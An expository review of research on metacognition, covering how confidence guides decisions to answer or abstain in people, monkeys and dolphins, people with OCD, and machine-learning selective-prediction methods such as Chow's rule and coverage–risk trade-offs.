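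Ingendahl's own experiments suggest that the harm comes from a change in control. In four experiments with about 130 people each, participants studied each pair for six seconds, and half of the participants gave a judgment after two seconds. In most of these experiments, people who made judgments reported using mental imagery less often for unrelated pairs and using no strategy more often. These differences statistically accounted for the poorer recall. People reported their strategies during or after the memory test, so their performance may have influenced their reports. But telling learners which strategy to use eliminated the harm, which supports the explanation.

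Making a judgment of learning can therefore affect the learning being judged. It can also make monitoring look more accurate, because people expect to remember related pairs better than unrelated ones, and asking for judgments widens that difference in recall. Experimenters who want to know how people monitor and control their study when nobody asks them for judgments need a comparison group that makes none.

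This problem does not undermine every finding. In Koriat's 1983 study, learners spent longer on hard pairs even when he didn't ask them for judgments. Ingendahl found that making judgments did not affect memory for general-knowledge facts, so the problem may be smaller outside word-pair experiments.

### Coupling in a loop

The simplest test of coupling is to record a judgment and see whether the next action depends on it. This test can miss cases in which judgment and action alternate. Koriat and colleagues describe how a familiar question may produce an early feeling of knowing, which prompts a memory search. The search turns up clues that strengthen or weaken the feeling, which can then affect whether the search continues. A researcher who recorded the feeling only after the search had ended would see no action follow it, and might wrongly conclude that it had not regulated the search.

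A better test would change how much effort people feel while learning without changing what they learn, check that their judgments shift, and then see whether their next study decisions shift too. The facial-expression experiment tested the effect of effort on judgments. Metcalfe and Finn tested the effect of judgments on decisions, and found that restudy choices followed judgments even when recall was equal.

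Monitoring and control can also be linked without being coupled. In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, students judged each pair after they had finished studying it and could not return to it. Their judgments may well have reflected their effort, but coupling requires judgments to affect behaviour. Under a strict coupling requirement, those judgments were not metacognition unless they changed how the students studied later pairs, which Koriat and colleagues did not test. A defender of the requirement could reply that the students would have used their judgments if they had been allowed to restudy. But this weakens the requirement, because monitoring would then count if it could regulate behaviour, even if it never did.

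## Withholding answers in people and opting out in animals

People who are allowed to decline a question can act on their confidence immediately, unlike the students in Koriat's experiments, who could not return to a word pair after judging it. Declining also requires no words, so researchers have adapted the option for dolphins, monkeys and, more recently, machines.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, illustrate the decision to give or withhold an answer with a witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Suppose five people were at the scene and she names three of them. Her report is 60% complete and 100% accurate. If she adds a fourth person who was not there, it is still 60% complete but only 75% accurate. She can make her report more accurate by leaving out names she doubts, but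 it will be less complete if any of those names are right.

### How people decide whether to answer

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a witness retrieves the best answer she can find, assesses the probability that it is correct, and volunteers it if that probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise, she withholds it. Her assessment is monitoring, and her decision to speak or stay silent is control.

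The confidence a person needs before answering should depend on the points at stake. Suppose a correct answer gains one point, an error loses c points and withholding an answer scores zero. An answer with probability p of being correct then scores p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A person should therefore answer when more than 50% confident if an error loses one point, but only when more than about 91% confident if it loses ten. In machine learning, Chow's rule uses penalties to set a threshold for declining to answer in much the same way.

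Each further gain in accuracy requires giving up more correct answers. Suppose a person's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she answers only when her confidence is at least t, the proportion of her answers that are correct is (1 + t)/2, and the proportion of all questions that she answers correctly is (1 − t²)/2. Raising the threshold t from 0 to 0.5 increases her accuracy from 50% to 75% but reduces her correct answers from 50% of the questions to 37.5%. Raising it to 0.9 increases her accuracy to 95% but reduces her correct answers to 9.5% of the questions.

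These costs shrink as her discrimination improves. If her confidence were unrelated to correctness, she would lose correct answers without becoming more accurate.

To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. Everyone first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again and could skip questions. Each correct answer earned one shekel, and each error cost some students one shekel and others ten.

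Comparing the two tests separates four things that a single score would combine. The proportion correct on the compulsory test measures memory. The relation between confidence and correctness measures monitoring. The relation between confidence and the decision to answer measures control sensitivity. The level of confidence that best divides the answers a person gave from those they withheld estimates their threshold.

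Koriat and Goldsmith used a correlation called gamma to measure how closely students' confidence in an answer was related to its correctness and to their decision to give it. Gamma would be 1 if, for example, every correct answer had higher confidence than every error. When students wrote their own answers, confidence had a correlation of 0.87 with correctness and 0.97 with the decision to answer. For multiple choice, the figures were 0.68 and 0.93. Students therefore relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better basis for deciding.

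The students' average threshold was 61% under the mild penalty and 84% under the severe one. They were right to raise it, but they raised it less than the payoffs justified. One reason may be that Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay a net loss, which made the severe penalty less severe than it looked. Overall, 92% of the students' decisions were consistent with a threshold, though Koriat and Goldsmith had chosen each student's threshold to fit those decisions.

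Students who wrote their answers got 47% right when they had to answer everything. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were right under the mild penalty and 88% under the severe one. But they answered only about 38% of all the questions correctly.

A second experiment included deceptive questions, which mislead people about what they know. For example, many people confidently answer Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. Thirty students answered a mixed list of deceptive and ordinary questions, again both with and without the option to skip, and with the mild penalty for errors.

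| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Correct when answering was compulsory | 28% | 12% |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Correlation of confidence with the decision to answer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated threshold | 68% | 63% |
| Correct among the answers they chose to give | 75% | 21% |

The students' confidence in their answers to the deceptive questions was almost useless for telling which were right, yet they still relied on it. The deceptive questions were also harder, but difficulty does not explain the result. Koriat and Goldsmith compiled a set of ordinary but very hard questions on which the students did just as badly when they had to answer (11% correct). When the students could skip questions in this set, 63% of the answers they gave were correct.

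This is good evidence of coupling in people. If the students had been following some accurate signal that their ratings missed, they would have withheld more of their errors on the deceptive questions. Some students took the test that allowed skipping before they had rated anything, and the order made little difference to the main results, so being asked for ratings did not create the link. As in Metcalfe and Finn's experiments on restudy, though, confidence and the decision to answer could have a common cause, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

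### Animals that decline

Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, point out that experiments on animals had measured monitoring only through control, because an animal cannot rate its confidence as a percentage. An animal that never declines a test may be unable to monitor itself, or it may monitor itself well but not act on the result.

The first such experiment, published by J. David Smith and colleagues in 1995, tested a dolphin named Natua. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes the design. Natua pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. He made more errors as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle that replaced the current tone with an easy one. Natua rarely used it after the lowest tones, but used it more often as the tones became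 harder to tell apart.

Smith's group later tested rhesus macaques on a visual task. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a monkey named Murph who judged whether a box of dots was sparse or dense. The boxes had 60 levels of density, and the boundary between sparse and dense lay between levels 30 and 31. A correct answer earned food, and an error brought a pause in which he could earn nothing. A third response simply moved him on to the next trial. Over about 3,000 trials, Murph chose this response most often near the boundary.

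Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment tested memory instead of perception. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. On some trials, before the test appeared, they could choose whether to take it. If they declined, they got a food they liked less than the reward for passing. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys' memory worsened and they declined more tests as the delay grew, but when they could choose, they remained accurate even after long delays. Shea and Heyes, in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, conclude more cautiously that at least one of the monkeys could predict its own success.

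The animal experiments closest to Koriat and Goldsmith's design compare tests that animals choose to take with tests they must take. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) made this comparison with monkeys that had to remember the order of a series of images. The monkeys most often declined the hardest tests, which were those on two images that had appeared with few others between them. They were also more accurate on the tests they chose than on the compulsory ones.

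Other experiments let animals look for missing information. In a 2004 study by Hampton and colleagues, rhesus monkeys chose among four opaque tubes, one of which contained food. They could look down the tubes before choosing, and they did so more often when they had not seen where the food went.

### Cues that anyone could use

Hampton's 2009 paper sets four criteria for demonstrating metacognition. Experimenters must identify a primary behaviour that they can score, such as picking the right picture, and the animal must do better on some occasions than others. They must also identify a secondary behaviour, such as declining a test, and show that it varies with performance on the primary one. An animal that monitored itself without acting on the result could not meet these criteria.

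Natua met all four, but Hampton argues that he could have done so with public information, which an observer could use just as well. Tones near 2,100 Hz had often led to errors, so he could have learned to press the third paddle whenever he heard one. He may also have been slow to choose between the main paddles on hard trials, which would have made him more likely to press the third.

Natua could also have used his own hesitation as a cue, much as he might have used the tone, if he had learned that hesitation usually ends in an error. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming reports in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* that the longer Natua hesitated, the more likely he was to choose the third option. This seemed to support the idea that he felt uncertain, but he could have been responding to the learned cue.

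Hampton's 2001 design avoids two of these problems. The monkeys chose whether to take the test before it appeared, so they had no pictures to waver between and no answer that could compete with declining. They could still have used the length of the delay as a cue, so experimenters have also run trials with no picture to remember. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) reports that monkeys tended to decline those tests too. This is harder to explain by delay alone, although a trial with no picture also looks different from the others.

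### Reward history

In 2012, Le Pelley asked whether animals' reward histories could explain their apparently metacognitive behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe a model of this kind, in which the animal learns how well each response has been rewarded at each density. Its tendency to answer "sparse" or "dense" is weaker near the boundary between the two, where it has made more errors, while its tendency to decline is moderate and the same at every density. The animal makes whichever response is strongest, so it declines the hard trials without assessing itself.

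Jozefowiez and colleagues, in *Metacognition in animals*, argue that a similar model can also explain why animals do better on tests they choose. They assume that perception is noisy, so the same box of dots looks slightly different each time. If a fairly sparse box looks close to the boundary, the animal is more likely to misjudge it, and its reward history also makes it more likely to decline the test. The tests it takes are therefore those it was more likely to pass.

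Smith and colleagues compared the reward-history model with one in which Murph declined whenever the density seemed to fall between two confidence limits. Both fitted his behaviour well. The reward-history model's predicted response proportions were off by an average of 0.019, and the confidence model's by 0.014. But when Smith and colleagues fitted the confidence model to the reward-history model's predictions, the average difference was 0.0013. The two models are almost the same mathematically, so a good fit is not evidence for either explanation.

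Murph earned nothing for declining, so reward had not made that response attractive in itself. But he could still have learned to avoid the densities that led to errors. To make such learning harder, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, withheld feedback on individual trials and moved monkeys between very different tasks. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials.

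Transfer to new material also counts against a simple reward-history explanation. In 2007 experiments by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys bet on their own answers. A high bet brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a low bet brought a small reward either way. The monkeys learned to bet in tasks such as picking the longest of nine lines. They then saw six pictures, tried to pick out one of them from a display of nine, and bet on their choice. They bet high more often when they were right. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, takes immediate transfer of this kind as evidence that monkeys are not just responding to familiar features of the stimuli. But Hampton notes that animals often take longer over wrong answers than right ones, and a monkey could use its own slowness as a cue in any task.

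### Risk and curiosity

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept that monkeys make flexible decisions that conditioning cannot explain, but they think these decisions are about the world. On their account, a monkey facing a difficult choice imagines answering, anticipates a dull pause without food, and finds moving on more appealing. It has to represent the likely outcomes of its actions but not its own uncertainty.

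Both sides have cited capuchin monkeys as evidence. *Metacognition is Prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which capuchins readily learned to make a "middle" response to boxes of medium density. In a matched task where they could decline the trial instead, they almost never did. If declining only required learning which response is rewarded for each stimulus, capuchins should have learned to decline too.

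Carruthers and Williams reply that capuchins may mind risk less than macaques. With two options, a guess succeeds half the time. When researchers later gave capuchins six options, so that guesses succeeded less than 20% of the time, the capuchins began to decline difficult trials. This weakens the argument from capuchins, but it does not show that their declining is first-order. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study also declined more often when errors carried a larger penalty, and they were clearly using their confidence. The capuchins' change in behaviour mainly shows that an animal may fail to decline for reasons other than an inability to monitor itself.

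Carruthers and Williams also cite a 2019 experiment they ran with Nicholson and others. Autistic and non-autistic adults did a task modelled on those given to monkeys, in which they could opt out, and separately rated their confidence in similar judgments. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic adults did worse than the non-autistic adults on the confidence task but equally well on the opt-out task. Carruthers and Williams conclude that opting out does not draw on the abilities people use to judge their own confidence. They acknowledge that people might have two separate forms of metacognition, though they see little reason to think so. A near-zero correlation could also arise if either task measured differences between people unreliably.

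They explain Hampton's memory test in the same way. A monkey that still remembers the picture expects to succeed and takes the test, while one that has forgotten it finds declining more attractive. The task therefore requires it "to have a memory, not to monitor its memory". Hampton's alternative is that the monkey assesses its memory, perhaps by detecting that one is present or by retrieving it and noticing how vivid it is. In both explanations the monkey's choice depends on the state of its memory, but they differ over whether responding to that state amounts to assessing it.

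Carruthers and Williams propose that a form of curiosity explains why some monkeys look before they choose. On their account, when a monkey cannot recall where the food is, this failure triggers a motivating state whose content is a question, such as "where is the food?" The question is about the food, not the monkey's knowledge. They compare this with pigeons, which will accept less food to learn sooner whether any is coming. They also cite infants who saw an object apparently pass through a wall and later banged it on a surface, as if to check whether it was solid.

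But if curiosity is so widespread, it is unclear why capuchins fail tests in which they need to look first. Carruthers and Williams suggest that capuchins prefer to try everything quickly, whereas macaques are more cautious. This is plausible, but it was not a prediction. They propose a better test, in which people would look for information while rating their confidence in something else. If the search is metacognitive, rating confidence should disrupt it more than an equally difficult task of another kind would.

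Couchman and colleagues also argue that Carruthers has already conceded the point. He had earlier proposed a gatekeeping mechanism that operates when an animal has competing plans of nearly equal strength. The mechanism stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger plan and makes it gather information instead. Couchman and colleagues say this mechanism fits the definition of metacognition because it assesses whether first-order cognition can produce a correct response and then changes the animal's strategy.

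The gatekeeper clearly exercises control, so it satisfies the coupling requirement if it monitors anything cognitive. Carruthers and Williams argue that metacognition must represent a process as well as regulate it. Attention, for instance, regulates perception, but nobody calls it metacognition. Nelson and Narens's framework seems to support them, since it requires the meta-level to hold a model of the object level. But the framework leaves open whether comparing the strengths of two plans counts as a simple model of them. The philosopher Joëlle Proust also defends a kind of metacognition that does not represent mental states.

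### Judging the trial or judging oneself

The psychologist Josef Perner offers an explanation that many of the experimental controls do not rule out. As Langland-Hassan presents it, the animal may decline a trial because it judges the trial to be difficult, which need not be a judgment about itself. This would explain why monkeys transfer what they have learned to new stimuli, since a memory test and a comparison of lines can both be difficult. The judgment can be about the trial even though difficulty depends on the animal's abilities, just as "this room is hot" is about the room even though whether it feels hot depends on the person in it.

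Langland-Hassan accepts that declining may be first-order in this sense but thinks it is still relevant to metacognition. On some philosophical accounts, people learn what they believe by considering the world, so they find out whether they believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining. These accounts have trouble explaining how people know that they have no opinion, because they cannot learn this from any fact about the weather. Langland-Hassan suggests that they could infer it from difficulty, with a rule such as "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". The difficulty must come from their own attempt to answer, not from a general impression that such questions are hard.

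This is a good reason to study animals that opt out, since they may have one of the abilities people use to recognise their own ignorance, but it is not evidence that the animals conclude that they don't know.

### The same procedure in artificial systems

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this procedure for AI systems. They tested deep reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn from rewards by trial and error, and vision-language models, which process images and text. The systems had to learn to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity. They received rewards for correct answers and punishments for errors, and could decline to answer. The researchers measured how often the systems declined and how this changed as the stimuli became more alike. They found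 "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty.

The reward-history explanation is even harder to rule out in agents trained by reinforcement learning than in monkeys. Le Pelley had to assume that an animal learns which responses are rewarded for which stimuli, whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent to do this. If responding to similar stimuli leads to errors that reduce reward, training will favour declining to respond to them. An agent could therefore decline whenever it should by following a learned rule about similarity, without estimating its own chance of being correct.

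Weak results are just as hard to interpret. A system might estimate its uncertainty well but never have learned to use that estimate when deciding whether to answer. Or, like the capuchins with two options, it might do well enough by guessing.

Stronger tests would give the system new kinds of stimuli without further rewards or feedback, and measure its confidence separately from its decision to answer, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with students. Researchers can also intervene inside an artificial system much more easily than in a monkey. If they find an internal signal that predicts the system's errors, they can raise or lower that signal while keeping the stimulus the same, and see whether the system declines to answer more or less often.

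## When people know but do not act on it

Koriat and Goldsmith's students relied on their confidence even when it misled them. Other people may have accurate confidence that has little effect on what they do. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is an obvious candidate, because patients often recognise that their compulsions, such as repeated hand washing, are excessive but still cannot stop.

### Catching particles

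Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, tested 24 people with OCD and 25 matched controls. On each of 300 trials, participants placed a "bucket" on the edge of a circle to catch a particle flying out from the centre, rated from 1 to 100 how confident they were of catching it, and then saw where it landed. They gained ten points for a catch and lost ten for a miss. The particles usually landed around the same spot, with a standard deviation of 12 degrees, but on each trial the spot had a one-in-eight chance of jumping somewhere new.

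A good player ignores small misses, which are mostly noise, but moves the bucket a long way after a jump. Vaghi and colleagues measured this with a learning rate, which is how far a player moves the bucket divided by how far the last particle missed it. If the particle lands 20 degrees away and the player moves the bucket 10 degrees towards it, the learning rate is 0.5. At a rate of 1, the player follows the latest particle and ignores the earlier ones.

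Vaghi and colleagues compared people with a statistical model that plays almost optimally. Its learning rate is α = Ω + (1 − Ω)(1 − υ), where Ω is its estimate of the probability that the spot has just jumped and υ is its confidence about where the spot was. If υ is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.24 after an unsurprising particle (Ω = 0.05) and 0.92 after a surprising one (Ω = 0.9). The model's confidence drops after a jump and recovers as more particles land. They then used regression to measure how closely people's bucket movements, and separately their confidence ratings, followed the quantities in the model.

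Patients had an average learning rate of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for controls. Their movements depended more on the size of the last miss (a coefficient of 0.57 vs. 0.26) and less on the probability of a jump (0.31 vs. 0.57). But their confidence fell and recovered much as the controls' did, and the influences on it did not differ significantly between the groups in the regressions.

Vaghi and colleagues also tested the link between confidence and action directly, by using changes in people's confidence to predict how far they moved the bucket. The coefficient was 0.05 for patients and 0.12 for controls. Among the patients, the link was weaker in those with more severe symptoms (a correlation of −0.43). The researchers concluded that the patients had an accurate picture of the task but failed to use it.

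There is limited evidence that the patients' confidence was accurate. Vaghi and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread, so they could not have detected general over- or underconfidence. Their regressions also explained only 11% to 15% of the variation in confidence, compared with over 80% for bucket movements, so a real difference in confidence would have been harder to find. With 24 patients, the true correlation with symptoms could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.71.

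The weaker link also does not show that confidence had stopped influencing action. People rated their confidence after moving the bucket, and Vaghi and colleagues suggest that a person's beliefs about the task shape actions and confidence in parallel. If so, confidence would not be regulating the controls' movements either. The patients would have a weaker relation between two effects of the same beliefs, rather than a failure of monitoring to guide control.

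### Later tests

Seow and Gillan (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, gave the same task to 437 people online, along with questionnaires about nine kinds of psychiatric symptom. Confidence and bucket movements were again less closely linked in people with more OCD symptoms, by about 15% for each standard deviation increase in symptom score. But the link was also weaker in people who scored higher on any of the other eight questionnaires, and this effect was significant for five.

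When Seow and Gillan reduced the answers to three broad dimensions, only compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought predicted a weaker link between confidence and action. People who scored high on this dimension moved the bucket normally, but their confidence was too high and responded less to jumps, to uncertainty about the spot and to whether they had caught the last particle. Vaghi and colleagues had found normal confidence and unusual actions. Either pattern weakens the link, so a weak link does not show whether monitoring or control is at fault.

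*Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Marzuki, Vaghi and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 adolescents with OCD and 46 without. The patients again had higher learning rates (0.90 against 0.61), mainly because they moved the bucket too far after small misses. The two groups had similar average confidence and a similar link between confidence and action (0.044 for patients against 0.053 for controls). In the healthy adolescents, this link was about as weak as in the adult patients in the original study. Marzuki and colleagues suggest that young people may still be learning to use their confidence, which would make any further weakening in those with OCD hard to detect.

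The measure may be part of the problem. In Loosen, Seow and Hauser's *Consistency within change* (2024), 219 members of the British public did the task twice, about 81 days apart. The strength of each person's link was fairly consistent within a session (about 0.75, where 1 is perfect) but much less consistent between sessions (0.43), so it is a poor measure of a lasting trait.

Loosen and colleagues also found no relation between the link and obsessive-compulsive symptoms (a correlation of −0.004). Unreliability does not easily explain this, because people reported their symptoms in the same session as the task. The sample should also have been large enough to detect a true correlation anywhere near −0.43. But probably few of these people had severe symptoms, so the result does not rule out a weaker link in patients.

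Other studies cast doubt on whether patients' confidence is normal. Hoven, Mulder and colleagues (2024), in *Lower confidence and increased error sensitivity in OCD patients*, found that patients were less confident than controls while learning in a changing environment. Dar, Sarna and colleagues (2022), in *Are people with obsessive-compulsive disorder under-confident in their memory and perception?*, combined 19 studies and found that patients' confidence was reduced more than their performance. In *The metacognitive paradox of OCD*, patients performed about as well as controls but were less confident (averaging 41 against 58 at the hardest level), even though their confidence was more sensitive to evidence from one trial to the next. Patients may therefore discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, and the rescaling in the original study would have hidden this.

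Seow and Gillan's explanation may not apply to patients either. In *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals*, Hoven, Rouault and colleagues (2023) point out that patients tend to be underconfident, whereas compulsive people in the general population tend to be overconfident or as confident as others.

The finding that people with OCD have higher learning rates has so far held up better than the finding that their confidence is more weakly linked to their actions. The original finding of a weaker link is a reason to think that people can know something and fail to use it, but it does not yet firmly demonstrate this.

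### Confidence and reminders

*Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studied a kind of control that particle-catching does not offer, the use of reminders, in 600 people from the general population. Participants dragged numbered circles off the screen in order, and had to remember to move certain circles to a particular side. For each of these they got right, they earned ten points if they relied on memory, or between two and nine points if they used reminders. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should be indifferent between the two when reminders earn six points.

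Participants overall favoured reminders more than the payoffs justified. This bias was weaker in more compulsive people, who were also more confident in their memory relative to how well they did. But the link between confidence and reminders was as strong in them as in everyone else. Accounting for confidence reduced the effect of compulsivity from −0.14 to −0.10, so their higher confidence explained only part of their weaker bias. Boldt and colleagues suggest that perfectionism or a wish to stay in control may explain the rest, though they did not measure either.

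This is only a partial test of whether confidence guides control. Participants rated their confidence once, before they knew about the reminders, so the study compares different people, not the same person's decisions at different moments. The overall correlation was also weak (−0.20), and some of it may be an artefact. Boldt and colleagues used the same estimate of each person's memory, based on just 24 circles, to calculate overconfidence and the preference for reminders. Chance errors in that estimate would produce a negative correlation even if confidence had no effect.

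### Telling a monitoring deficit from a control deficit

Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure distinguishes the two deficits more clearly because it measures monitoring and control sensitivity separately. Someone with a monitoring deficit would be confident in the wrong answers but would still act on that confidence, while someone with a control deficit would know which answers were doubtful and give them anyway.

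Learning rates cannot show whether people misjudge their uncertainty or judge it correctly without adjusting their behaviour. Loosen and colleagues cite a study in which people with schizophrenia, doing a version of the particle task, tended either to ignore new outcomes or to follow them completely. Either explanation could account for this result.

The opposite dissociation would be sensible control without an accurate report. Seow and Gillan's compulsive participants come close, since they moved the bucket appropriately while their confidence responded too little to the evidence. Another possible case is the autistic adults described by Carruthers and Williams, who opted out as well as others did but were worse at rating their confidence. People also tend to slow down after making a mistake, and Boldt and Gilbert (2022) note in *Partially overlapping neural correlates of metacognitive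 monitoring and metacognitive control* that people are often unaware of such errors.

These cases are suggestive at best. Seow and Gillan did not reward accurate ratings, so some people may have rated carelessly. More importantly, good control without a good report does not show monitoring. A player can move the bucket sensibly by tracking where particles land, which is a first-order explanation. To show that people monitor themselves without being able to report it, an experimenter would have to find a signal that tracks the person's own errors, change it without changing the task, and see their behaviour change while their reports stay the same.

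### Looking for the link in the brain

If monitoring and control can occur separately, they might depend on different processes in the brain. Boldt and Gilbert scanned 21 people who were judging shapes while remembering to press a different button when a target colour appeared. In some blocks, participants rated how confident they were of remembering the colour, but their rating did not affect whether they got a reminder. In others, they rated how much they wanted a reminder, and a higher rating made them more likely to get one.

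Boldt and Gilbert then trained a computer program to tell high ratings from low ones using patterns of brain activity, and it did better than chance for both confidence and the desire for reminders. Across the brain regions that carried information about the ratings, a program trained on one kind of rating did worse when tested on the other. It should have done equally well if wanting a reminder were simply low confidence. In a search of the whole brain, a program trained on the desire for reminders could tell high confidence from low using activity in part of the left frontal cortex, but the reverse did not work.

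Boldt and Gilbert conclude that the patterns overlap partially. The overlap is evidence that the two judgments share some information but does not show that confidence causes the desire for a reminder. Participants rated individual colours similarly in both conditions (an average correlation of 0.76), so the shared pattern could reflect something else about the colours, such as how much people liked them.

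The differences are also ambiguous, since they could come from separate mechanisms for monitoring and control, or from a single mechanism, with effort, fatigue or reward also affecting decisions about reminders. Neither kind of rating predicted whether people later remembered the colour, so the experiment also cannot show how accurate monitoring guides control. A stronger test would disrupt the frontal region, for example with magnetic stimulation, and check whether confidence changes without a change in the desire for reminders, or vice versa.

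### Three ways to fail to act

Someone who expects to forget an appointment may still set no reminder, for any of three reasons. Her doubt may play no part in the decision, even though she would report it if asked. It may play a part but be outweighed by another goal, such as a wish to manage without help. Or she may have no useful way to act on it, because the only reminder she could set is a note she would never read.

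Boldt and colleagues' task could be adapted to tell these apart. Suppose a circle remembered unaided earns 10 points and one remembered with a reminder earns r points. Let p be a person's confidence that she will remember a circle unaided, q her chance of remembering it with a reminder, and k the value in points she places on doing without one. She should choose the reminder when rq > 10p + k. Now suppose three people are each 60% confident in their unaided memory, but all refuse reminders even when r is nine. The first ignores her confidence and acts as if she always remembers. The second takes her confidence into account but values doing without reminders at five points. The third gets no improvement in memory from reminders. Each change below starts from this situation.

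| Reason for refusing | Confidence falls to 30% | All points rise tenfold | Reminders become fully effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt does not reach the decision | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Another goal outweighs it | Accepts above 8 points | Accepts above 65 points | Still refuses |
| No useful action | Still refuses | Still refuses | Accepts above 6 points |

The experimenter would need to lower confidence without affecting memory, perhaps with misleading feedback, and to ask for a confidence rating before every choice. Asking might itself bring the doubt to mind, which would also be informative. If someone started using reminders only when she had just rated her confidence, her doubt had probably already been available without affecting her choices.

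In the particle task, patients always had a useful action, since they could leave the bucket where it was. The other two explanations remain possible. Marzuki and colleagues speculate that a small miss may make patients feel that the bucket is "not just right", which would give them a competing goal. Acting on that feeling would lose them few particles. During a long stable period, a player with a constant learning rate of 0.52 would catch about 80% of the particles, and one with a rate of 0.31 about 83%. Larger rewards might therefore be enough to make patients follow their confidence.

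It can also be hard to tell whether someone has the relevant knowledge. *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty* describes a game in which players could combine what they saw in each round to work out a larger pattern. The patients did not seem to use this pattern in individual rounds, but the researchers could not tell whether the patients had failed to learn it or had learned it without applying it.

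Even the reminder experiment cannot distinguish someone with an absolute rule against reminders from someone whose doubt has no influence on her decision. Both would refuse reminders at any price and any level of confidence. Offering a different kind of help, such as extra time to memorise the circles, would show whether the person acts on her doubt when the rule does not apply.

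## Selective prediction, deferral and asking for help in machine learning

Psychologists have to infer from behaviour whether a person's confidence affects what they do, but in many machine-learning systems engineers build that link in. The model produces an answer and a confidence score, and a rule uses the score to decide whether to release the answer. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. It goes back to 1957, when C. K. Chow studied it for character-recognition machines.

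### Chow's rule

Suppose a model incurs a loss of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for abstaining. If its best answer has probability p of being correct, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer when p is at least 1 − c. Koriat and Goldsmith's mild and severe penalties correspond to c = 1/2 and c = 1/11.

Suppose a model's best answers to four questions have probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 of being correct. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss c of 0.3, the threshold under Chow's rule is 0.7, so the model answers the first two questions and abstains on the others. Its expected total loss is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.85, compared with 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.25 if it answered all four. The loss from abstaining can also differ between questions, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in that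 more general form.

To apply the rule optimally, the model needs only to put each probability on the correct side of the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which never happens in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where it makes no difference whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the model should answer either way. In the four-question example, if the model overestimated its chances on the first two questions, its expected cost would not change. If it put its chance on the third question at 0.75 instead of 0.6, it would answer that question too, and its expected cost would rise to 0.95.

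### Coverage and selective risk

Engineers often cannot say how much is lost when a model abstains, for example when an autopilot disengages and hands over to the driver. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), who give this example in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate.

This approach uses two measures: coverage, the proportion of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk, its average loss on those inputs. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate on the answered inputs. If g(x) is 1 when the system answers input x and 0 when it abstains, and ℓ is the loss, then coverage is φ = E[g(x)] and selective risk is R = E[ℓ · g(x)]/φ. Lowering the threshold on the four questions raises both.

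| Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Expected cost if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 25% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 21.7% | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 100% | 31.3% | 1.25 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained network. Their confidence score is the network's largest output, the one for the category it predicts. They sort labelled examples by this score and search for a threshold that keeps the error rate below the user's limit with 99.9% probability, while letting the network answer as many inputs as possible.

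They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images. With an error limit of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

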